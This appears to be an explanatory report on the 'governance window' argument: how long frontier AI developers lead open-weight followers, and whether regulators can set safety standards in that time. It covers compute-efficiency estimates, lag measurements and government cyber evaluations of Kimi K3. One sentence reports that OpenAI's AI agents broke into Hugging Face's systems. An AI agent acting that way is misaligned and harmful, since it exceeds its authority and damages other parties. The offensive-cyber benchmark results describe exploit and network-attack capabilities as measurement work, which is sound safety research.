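# The governance window argument: whether a few developers' temporary lead in AI gives regulators time to set safety standards

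## What does the governance window argument claim?

According to the governance window argument, governments should set rules for dangerous AI abilities before they spread beyond the companies that first develop them. A handful of well-funded companies build the most capable AI systems, and when one of them develops a new ability, nobody else has it for a while. Some of these abilities are dangerous, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Proponents want governments to use this period, the governance window, to decide how companies must test, protect and release the systems that have such abilities. Regulators have only a few large firms to deal with during the window, but once an ability spreads, they have to deal with anybody who can rent enough computers.

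An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Training requires compute, measured in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), and only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest existing capability. A model is closed if its developer keeps the parameters private, so that outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own service or not at all. The developer can still refuse a request, shut an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain it, and nobody can withdraw it.

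Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developers to other companies, states and individuals, whether through a published model, theft or a rival's own work. The lead is how long it would take a particular group of followers to catch up with frontier developers. Its length depends on the group, since a rival with billions to spend will catch up sooner than a university laboratory. A safety standard is a stated requirement for testing, securing, reporting on or releasing a model, whether a company adopts it freely or a law imposes it.

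### The four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. A few frontier developers reach dangerous capabilities before anyone else does.
2. Others get the same capabilities only after some time.
3. Within that time, institutions can set standards that change what the developers do.
4. Those standards still reduce harm after the capability has spread.

If all four premises hold, governments have good reason to start writing safety standards immediately, while the lead lasts. Each premise could be false, and different evidence bears on each.

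Premise 1 would be false if dangerous capabilities first appeared in cheap models, or in models from companies that no regulator was watching. It could also be true but useless in practice, because a leading developer that hasn't noticed what its dangerous model can do has nothing to report.

Premise 2 is about how long the lead lasts, so measurement can refute it. If open-weight models regularly matched new frontier models within weeks, or if thieves regularly stole the frontier models' parameters before release, there would technically still be a lead, but it would be too short for anyone to use.

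Premise 3 is that institutions can act within that time. It would count against this premise if, for one capability after another, rules came into force only after the followers had caught up. It would also count against it if rules arrived in time but made no difference, because companies ignored them or regulators could not check compliance. Someone can accept that the leaders arrive first and that others take a year to follow, and still doubt that any parliament can act within a year.

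Premise 4 is false if harm, once the capability is everywhere, reaches the level it would have reached with no standards. This could happen because a rule that binds five companies does not bind a person who downloads an open-weight model with the same capability two years later. The standards would then have only delayed the harm, which may be worthwhile but is less than lasting protection. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that as the number of advanced developers grows, it becomes less feasible to control which systems people build and how those systems spread. They want societies to also work on reducing the harm that follows from a given amount of diffusion. On their view, then, a standard for developers would need support from measures outside the AI industry.

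### How the idea developed

The reasoning began with *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, in which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if machine learning needed less data for the same result. They found that this improvement would let more actors reach a given level of performance (the access effect), but would also raise the performance of those already ahead (the performance effect). Small firms would therefore not necessarily catch up with big firms that have large datasets.

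Tucker and colleagues also considered misuse, which becomes more likely as more actors gain a capability. Their example was deepfakes. A system that needs thousands of hours of video of its victim is a much smaller threat than one that needs 32 frames, as a 2019 system did. But wider access also helps defenders. A tool that finds software vulnerabilities is as useful to a programmer who wants to patch them before release as it is to an attacker, so the net effect depends on which side gains more in a given field. Tucker and colleagues noted that governments have different options when the industry is concentrated than when it is decentralised, but they did not suggest that regulators use the time before access widens.

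*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) brings regulators into the argument. The white paper, whose many contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The definition includes "could" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted some of the rules to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. It excludes narrow models, even harmful ones, on the ground that more targeted laws suit them better.

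Anderljung and colleagues saw three difficulties for a regulator. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model after release, and capabilities spread. They called the third difficulty the Proliferation Problem. A developer may publish its model, thieves may take it, or others may build their own, commonly within one to two years of the first announcement. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a language model that outperformed it, whereas an open reproduction of the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 took about two years. When Meta let approved researchers download its model LLaMA in early 2023, users posted the parameters on several websites within a week.

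Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to begin while a company is still developing a model, because dangerous capabilities released with it may soon reach criminals and hostile governments. They proposed a process for writing standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what companies are building, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Their initial standards would have developers assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, base the release decision on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring for new capabilities afterwards. They treated the spread of AI capabilities mainly as a reason to act quickly. They came closer to the later governance window argument when they compared AI developers to security researchers, who keep quiet about a flaw until the company concerned has had time to issue a patch. They thought developers might similarly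 withhold the parameters of dangerous models until they could show that safe deployment was feasible.

In the same year, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) joined the two lines of thought in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They applied the 2020 paper's analysis of data, which they credited, to spending on compute. Suppose that a very large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each spend a fixed sum on training while training grows more efficient. The investor gets some "Capability X" first, the company later and the individual last, by which time the investor has capabilities that neither of the others can reach. If X is dangerous, society's options depend on how much time passes between its discovery and its reaching malicious or irresponsible actors. They called this time the "critical period". They wanted governments to use it to require thorough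 evaluations and information sharing, and to prepare defences, including controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They allowed that some specialised biological models might be dangerous and need little compute, an exception that bears on premise 1.

On this account, every dangerous capability has its own critical period, so windows open and close repeatedly, and a government that has missed one may be in time for the next. It is less clear when each period starts, because Pilz and colleagues count from the discovery of a capability in one passage and from the developer's disclosure of it in another. Suppose that a model acquires a capability in January, its developer notices in March and tells the government in May, and followers have the same capability in October. The developer's lead is nine months, but the regulator has known about the capability for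 only five of them.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the phrase "governance window" for a period in which large organisations' models have a big advantage over those that everyone can use. During this period, trusted organisations would gain experience with powerful models and design safety procedures before such models become ubiquitous. The paper adds that if the window is valuable enough, investing faster in AI might be good for safety, because a wider gap leaves more time for safety research. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses a closely related term, "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Helen Toner* describes these as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it, which society needs in order to build resilience. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner considers making the most of these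 buffers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading.

OpenAI, a frontier developer, made the argument itself on 9 September 2026, in a post by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote of "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" and called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. The post includes all four premises, though he does not argue for them one by one. He wants the requirements to apply to the few well-resourced laboratories that develop the most capable systems. He expects those systems' capabilities to spread as models from around the world, including open ones, approach today's frontier. He thinks Congress can act before it adjourns, with the states filling the gap in the meantime, and he wants the safeguards to last.

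AB 1864, one of four California bills that Lehane endorsed in the post, most clearly shows what lasting might mean. It would require companies that supply synthetic genes, or the machines for producing them, to follow federal screening standards. Screening a DNA order works the same way whichever AI model the customer has consulted. Another of the bills, AB 1405, would set requirements for AI auditors, but an audit covers only a developer that undergoes one. Lehane doesn't estimate how long the window will stay open.

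### Three meanings of "window"

The post is harder to read than it looks, because Lehane uses "window" for three different things.

He borrows one of them from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The following month, in *The Defender’s Window*, Brockman urged organisations to use AI to fix their own security flaws before attackers used it to exploit them. Brockman wrote that OpenAI had released its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that other companies had since published open-weight models that were only a few months behind. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also refers to a "limited window". Diffusion closes both the defenders' window and the governance window, but the defenders' task is to repair security flaws. Hospitals and water companies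 could patch all their systems without any new law, and even a good law could leave existing flaws unrepaired.

The term "policy window" comes from political science and need not involve technology. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises the framework behind it, which John Kingdon introduced in a 1984 book. Kingdon described three separate streams: problems that compete for policymakers' attention, proposals that people inside and outside government have worked out, and political conditions such as the national mood. A policy window is an often brief chance to join the three and get an issue onto the agenda. Kingdon called the people who spend their time and money on joining them "policy entrepreneurs". A policy window can open years after a capability has spread, and it can close while one company still has the capability to itself, because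 attention has moved elsewhere. Kingdon's metaphors have confused even his followers, and DeLeo and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that scholars used his terms without agreeing on what they meant.

Lehane moves between three senses of "window". He refers by name to the defenders' window that Brockman describes, then tells policymakers that they face "an analogous moment", which is the governance window. His title and closing section are about the policy window. Capabilities have just jumped, several bills are taking shape in Congress, and OpenAI now supports some state bills that it had not endorsed before. A problem, a set of proposals and a favourable political moment have therefore come together. Lehane fits the description of a policy entrepreneur.

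The deadlines are different, though, because the date Congress adjourns has no bearing on when an open-weight model will match the one that worries him. He also shifts the meaning of the governance window when he says it closes once AI capabilities "outpace the institutions" that govern them. That could happen inside a single company, even if the capabilities never spread beyond it. In the chapters below, "governance window" always means the time before a capability becomes widely available.

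*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concerns a different deadline, the point after which governments could no longer restrain AI development even if they decided to. Barnett lists the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the things that could remove that option. The loss would be permanent, and he warns that nobody may be able to tell when it happens. Missing this deadline would be worse than missing the critical period for a single capability.

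OpenAI has an interest in the rules it proposes, since it is one of the few companies they would bind and has much to gain from influencing them. Six days after Lehane's post, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC, a type of American campaign fund, that seeks to have federal law override state AI laws. On 1 November, two days before the midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described in *Behind the Curtain* an OpenAI "power play" for the period after the vote, when they expected Washington to be harsher on AI companies.

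## Why do the largest developers reach new capabilities first?

Premises 1 and 2 both depend on what training costs. If giving a model a new ability costs a huge sum today and less next year, the biggest spenders will get the ability first and others will follow as the price falls. Pilz and colleagues built a small formal model of this idea, which can also be used to estimate how long a follower has to wait.

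### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance from capability. Performance is something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word in a text. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, such as solving a programming problem. Performance rises continuously as training improves, but capabilities may emerge abruptly and are harder to predict.

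Money becomes performance in two steps. A developer invests a sum i, in dollars, and hardware prices determine how many operations that sum buys. The result is the compute budget b:

b = f_h(i)

The function f_h is hardware price performance. What the developer gets out of the budget then depends on its algorithms. If it has enough training data, it reaches performance p:

p = f_a(b)

Here f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Putting the first equation into the second gives compute efficiency, f_c, which runs straight from dollars to performance:

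p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Both steps get cheaper over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition accuracy every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

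This improvement produces both the access effect and the performance effect. Suppose that $10 million buys a certain performance this year. Next year f_c is higher for every sum, so $10 million buys better performance (the performance effect), and a developer who only wants this year's performance can spend less (the access effect). On a graph of performance against spending, the curve slopes upwards, so moving it up also moves it to the left.

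In their example of the investor, the company and the individual, Pilz and colleagues assume at first that all three benefit equally from better efficiency and that each can use only the models it trains itself. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At time 0, nobody can afford to train such a model. Better efficiency lets the investor do so at time 1, the company at time 2 and the individual at time 3. By then the investor may have found a Capability Y, and the sequence starts again. The investor's larger budget is enough to put it first, even if its researchers are no better than the others'.

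### How long does a follower have to wait?

Pilz and colleagues put no dates on times 0 to 3. Two numbers are enough to do so, though the calculation that follows is the author's own arithmetic and not theirs. Let R be the leader's spending divided by the follower's, and let g be the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year. When the leader first reaches Capability X, it costs the leader's whole budget, or R times what the follower can pay. After t years the cost has fallen by a factor of g^t. The follower can afford it when g^t = R, so

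t = ln R / ln g

The table shows how many years each of three followers with constant budgets would wait if the leader spent $300 million on a training run (author's arithmetic).

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Rival with $150 million (R = 2) | Company with $10 million (R = 30) | Individual with $10,000 (R = 30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.6 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| 6-fold | 0.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 60-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

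The company has a thousand times the individual's budget, yet the individual waits only about three times as long, because the wait grows with the logarithm of R. The wait also depends heavily on the follower, so a regulator worried about a lone criminal may have years to set standards, while one worried about a rival developer with half the leader's budget has months at most.

Strictly, g should include the falling price of chips, which the published estimates omit because they measure operations, not dollars. If the price performance of chips doubles every two years, the company's wait drops from 3.1 to about 2.4 years in the first row and from 1.9 to 1.6 in the second. The wait hardly changes at 60-fold.

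### Where the values of g come from

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of just under threefold a year. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem.

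The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They used results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + q

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and q stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at families of models that share the same algorithms and data and differ in compute. Whatever improvement compute could not explain, they credited to q. The yearly saving in compute is then e raised to the power of the yearly rise in q divided by k, which came to about six.

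That division makes the result sensitive to small errors in k. If k is slightly too low, the calculation attributes to algorithms some of the gains that came from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. LLaMA 2 implied a fourfold saving a year and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one. Including the uncertainty within each family, the estimates ranged from no saving to a fiftyfold one.

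The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For a given score on a composite of benchmarks, the post finds the least training compute that any model had used to reach it by each date between 2023 and 2025, and measures how fast that minimum fell. Across many scores, the median rate is sixteenfold a year, and an average that uses the author's subjective weights is about sixtyfold. MIRI's best guess is lower, at twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

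The three estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* distinguishes how fast others reproduce an existing capability with less compute from how fast better algorithms improve the best models. Unlike the leader, followers know that the capability is possible, and they may be able to train on the outputs of a model that already has it. Ho, Denain and colleagues left such distilled models out of their main estimate, which makes sense for measuring how fast algorithms improve. But g in the formula above covers catching up by any means, so MIRI's measure is closer to what the governance window argument needs.

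It is also the noisiest of the three. For one score level, the fitted rate was nearly 30,000-fold a year. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that two unusually wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the results. The reader withdrew the claim after the author removed both models and got a weighted average of 44-fold and a median that was still sixteenfold. The reader still thought the method overstated catch-up, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low. The reader's central forecast was that the minimum compute for one score would fall about thirteenfold in the next year, and the author's was twentyfold.

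Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and others, and offers a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author, who worked on the 2024 paper, accepts the criticism that his earlier work wrongly treated all developers as having equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Correcting that assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

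The value of g may not be the same for everyone, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from older LSTM networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benefit of that switch grows with scale. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most gains are like this, someone with a tiny budget gets only a fraction of them, and the individual in the table waits longer than the formula predicts. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to models 100,000 times larger.

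Small models provide some evidence against this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among ten major developers, the size of the smallest training run that reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell fiftyfold over the period. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold, so models from small training runs shared in the gains.

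### What changes the result

The leader's budget grows over time. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. Such growth raises R for each new capability, but it doesn't delay a follower who wants an existing one, since the cost of that capability keeps falling. If the leader doubles its spending every two years and the company in the table keeps its budget constant, then at g = 3 the company takes almost four months longer to match each year's new capabilities than the previous year's. At g = 60, it takes only one month longer (author's arithmetic). Followers can also raise their spending. If the company doubles its budget every year, the effect is the same as doubling g, so at g = 3 it catches up in 1.9 years instead of 3.1.

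Developers also differ in their algorithms. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4. When leaders keep their methods secret, followers have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the methods, or find them independently. Finding them independently may be difficult without money. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest past advances in algorithms took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small laboratory might therefore have the right idea but too little compute to show that it works.

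Proprietary techniques seem to matter less at the frontier than below it, though. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which leaves little for such techniques to explain. They estimated that, below the frontier, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Two followers with identical budgets could therefore wait very different lengths of time, and R alone would not show the difference.

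When performance on a task has a ceiling, a leader close to it gains little from further efficiency improvements, while followers keep improving until they catch up. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from doing it slightly better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* extends this argument to cases without a hard ceiling. Each further increase in compute improves next-word prediction by less than the one before, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that these diminishing returns are strong enough that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's would eventually have little advantage. If they are right, the sequence from Capability X to Capability Y eventually ends. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders near a ceiling could still run many more copies of their models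 than anyone else, which would help with defence.

Capability thresholds can give one developer a temporary monopoly on an ability, even if its lead in performance is slim. Language models, for example, were poor at adding three-digit numbers until, at a certain scale, they improved sharply. If a dangerous ability appears in this way, the leader's model may have it while a slightly weaker model lacks it almost entirely. However, regulators could not assume that a follower still failing the relevant test is far behind, because it may be just short of the threshold. Pilz and colleagues consider most thresholds gradual, with rapid improvement rather than a single jump.

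This reasoning may not apply to the specialised biological models that Pilz and colleagues treat as an exception. They worry about models similar to AlphaFold that predict how viral proteins interact with the body. AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. If a dangerous capability needs so little compute from the start, thousands of laboratories can reach it as soon as it becomes possible, and the largest developers have no particular advantage.

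### Does training compute still decide capability?

The argument so far assumes that a model's capability depends mainly on its training compute. Mertens and colleagues support this well at the frontier, where the training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied. Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score, so it is a poor guide to what any one smaller model can do. They also calculated compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which leaves out the compute the model later uses to answer questions.

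This later use, inference compute, became much more important when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it generally does better the longer it works. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance on a task as much as increasing pre-training compute by a factor of three to ten. He estimates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute.

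A follower could then make up for a small training budget by using more inference compute, without waiting. At Ord's rates, the company that the leader outspends thirtyfold could close the gap on a given task with between 30 and about 1,250 times the usual inference compute (author's arithmetic). Doing this for millions of customers would be ruinously expensive, but a criminal may have only a few tasks. Ord makes this point about people seeking information for chemical or biological weapons. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* cites a paper in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Many attackers could afford a hundred times that price. The LessWrong reader who had challenged the estimate of g replied that the cost of inference would matter on harder tasks.

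Ord expects extra inference compute to help most on tasks where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. This is a concern for cybersecurity, because an attacker can easily check whether an exploit works. Even on such tasks, the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude more inference compute, and further progress takes substantial research and engineering. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports sharply diminishing returns to inference compute even on the time horizon used by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. This metric is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, and it has no upper limit.

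Leaders can also buy inference compute, and they use it on better models, so Ord still expects the most capable systems to come from developers with a great deal of compute. He suggests that inference might even widen their lead if a developer uses a lot of it to produce answers, trains a new model to give those answers straight away, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go this way, but as of October 2025 Ord had not seen a laboratory do it successfully with a language model.

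Inference compute thus affects who can catch up, and on which tasks, more than who arrives first. Large spenders keep their advantage, and it returns with each new capability as long as performance can still rise, but how long it lasts is uncertain. Even with R fixed at 30, MIRI's interval for g allows the company's wait to be anything from under eight months to almost five years (author's arithmetic). Refining the formula will not narrow that range without dated observations of when followers caught up.

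## How many months does the lead last?

In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models are two to seven months behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the lead against open-weight models because publication gives a clear date after which anyone with enough hardware has the capability.

### General benchmarks

The simplest way to measure the lead is to take a new open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for releases since May 2024, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over time. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On 3 December,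 Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released and grows by a day every day after that. The release-day lag can also be shorter than the governance window for a particular capability. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a score slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro's, and no earlier open-weight model had reached that score. A closed model might have had the ability since the spring, but the ability would have spread only on 4 November.

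Epoch AI averages the lag over time instead, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test favors open-weight models, because one counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples drawn from the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average rose to six months.

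On an average day in that period, the best closed model was 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress (author's arithmetic). If open-weight models improved at the same rate, they would need about seven months to reach the level the best closed model had on that day, nearly twice the headline figure.

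*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models were catching up faster. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and tests each era's models on the benchmarks of the time. The time open-weight models took to match the closed model that started the era halved with each new era. This is compatible with Epoch's stable average, because Epoch measures the lag behind the best closed model, which keeps improving, while Cloutier and colleagues measure the time to reach a fixed target. The governance window for a single capability also ends when open-weight models reach a fixed target, so windows could be getting shorter even if open-weight models stay about four months behind the frontier.

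These lags are also hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates of g, the yearly fall in the cost of a capability. The formula t = ln R / ln g implies that a follower that catches up in four months must spend 69% as much as the leader if g is 3, but only 26% if g is 60 (author's arithmetic). Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

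### Cyber benchmarks

The general indexes give little information about dangerous abilities in particular, but hacking has been measured directly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and found that the Chinese models were four to seven months behind. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months.

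The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack by itself. On a range called "The Last Ones", an attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the cyber frontier when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on this range was longer than the headline figure of seven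 months.

UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also warns that although GLM-5.2 matched the models of February 2026, this doesn't predict when open-weight models will match those of April. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6. The model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it was further behind overall than in hacking.

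The latest cyber estimate, dated 16 October 2026, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. It puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of Epoch's index. That version uses about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. Epoch found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, a jump that lengthens the lag of every developer that has not yet matched it.

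| Published | Source | What the tests cover | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Epoch AI | General performance | Models that fit on consumer hardware | A year or less |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | General (ECI) | Best open-weight models, Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General (ECI) | Best open-weight models, Jan to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 if ties don't count |
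| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General and cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 on cyber |
| Sept 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | Open-weight models | About 7 months |
| Oct 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
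| Dec 2026 | Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

### The joint test of Kimi K3

A model can be close to the frontier on general benchmarks but far from it on a dangerous skill. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

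One of their tests was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score depends on how many milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 on none.

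The difference is so wide partly because a few closed models had moved well ahead of the rest. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. The settings may have differed, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier test, but Kimi K3 was evidently much closer to these two models than to the leaders.

On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least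 once (author's arithmetic). On a real network, however, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a path through it.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less from the closed models than the institutes did in these tests, and might prefer a weaker open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

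The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench. The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion in separate tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but no verified solution to any challenge in Irregular's hardest set.

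The Decoder offers a possible reason for the uneven results. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about exploits. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they don't prove the accusation.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

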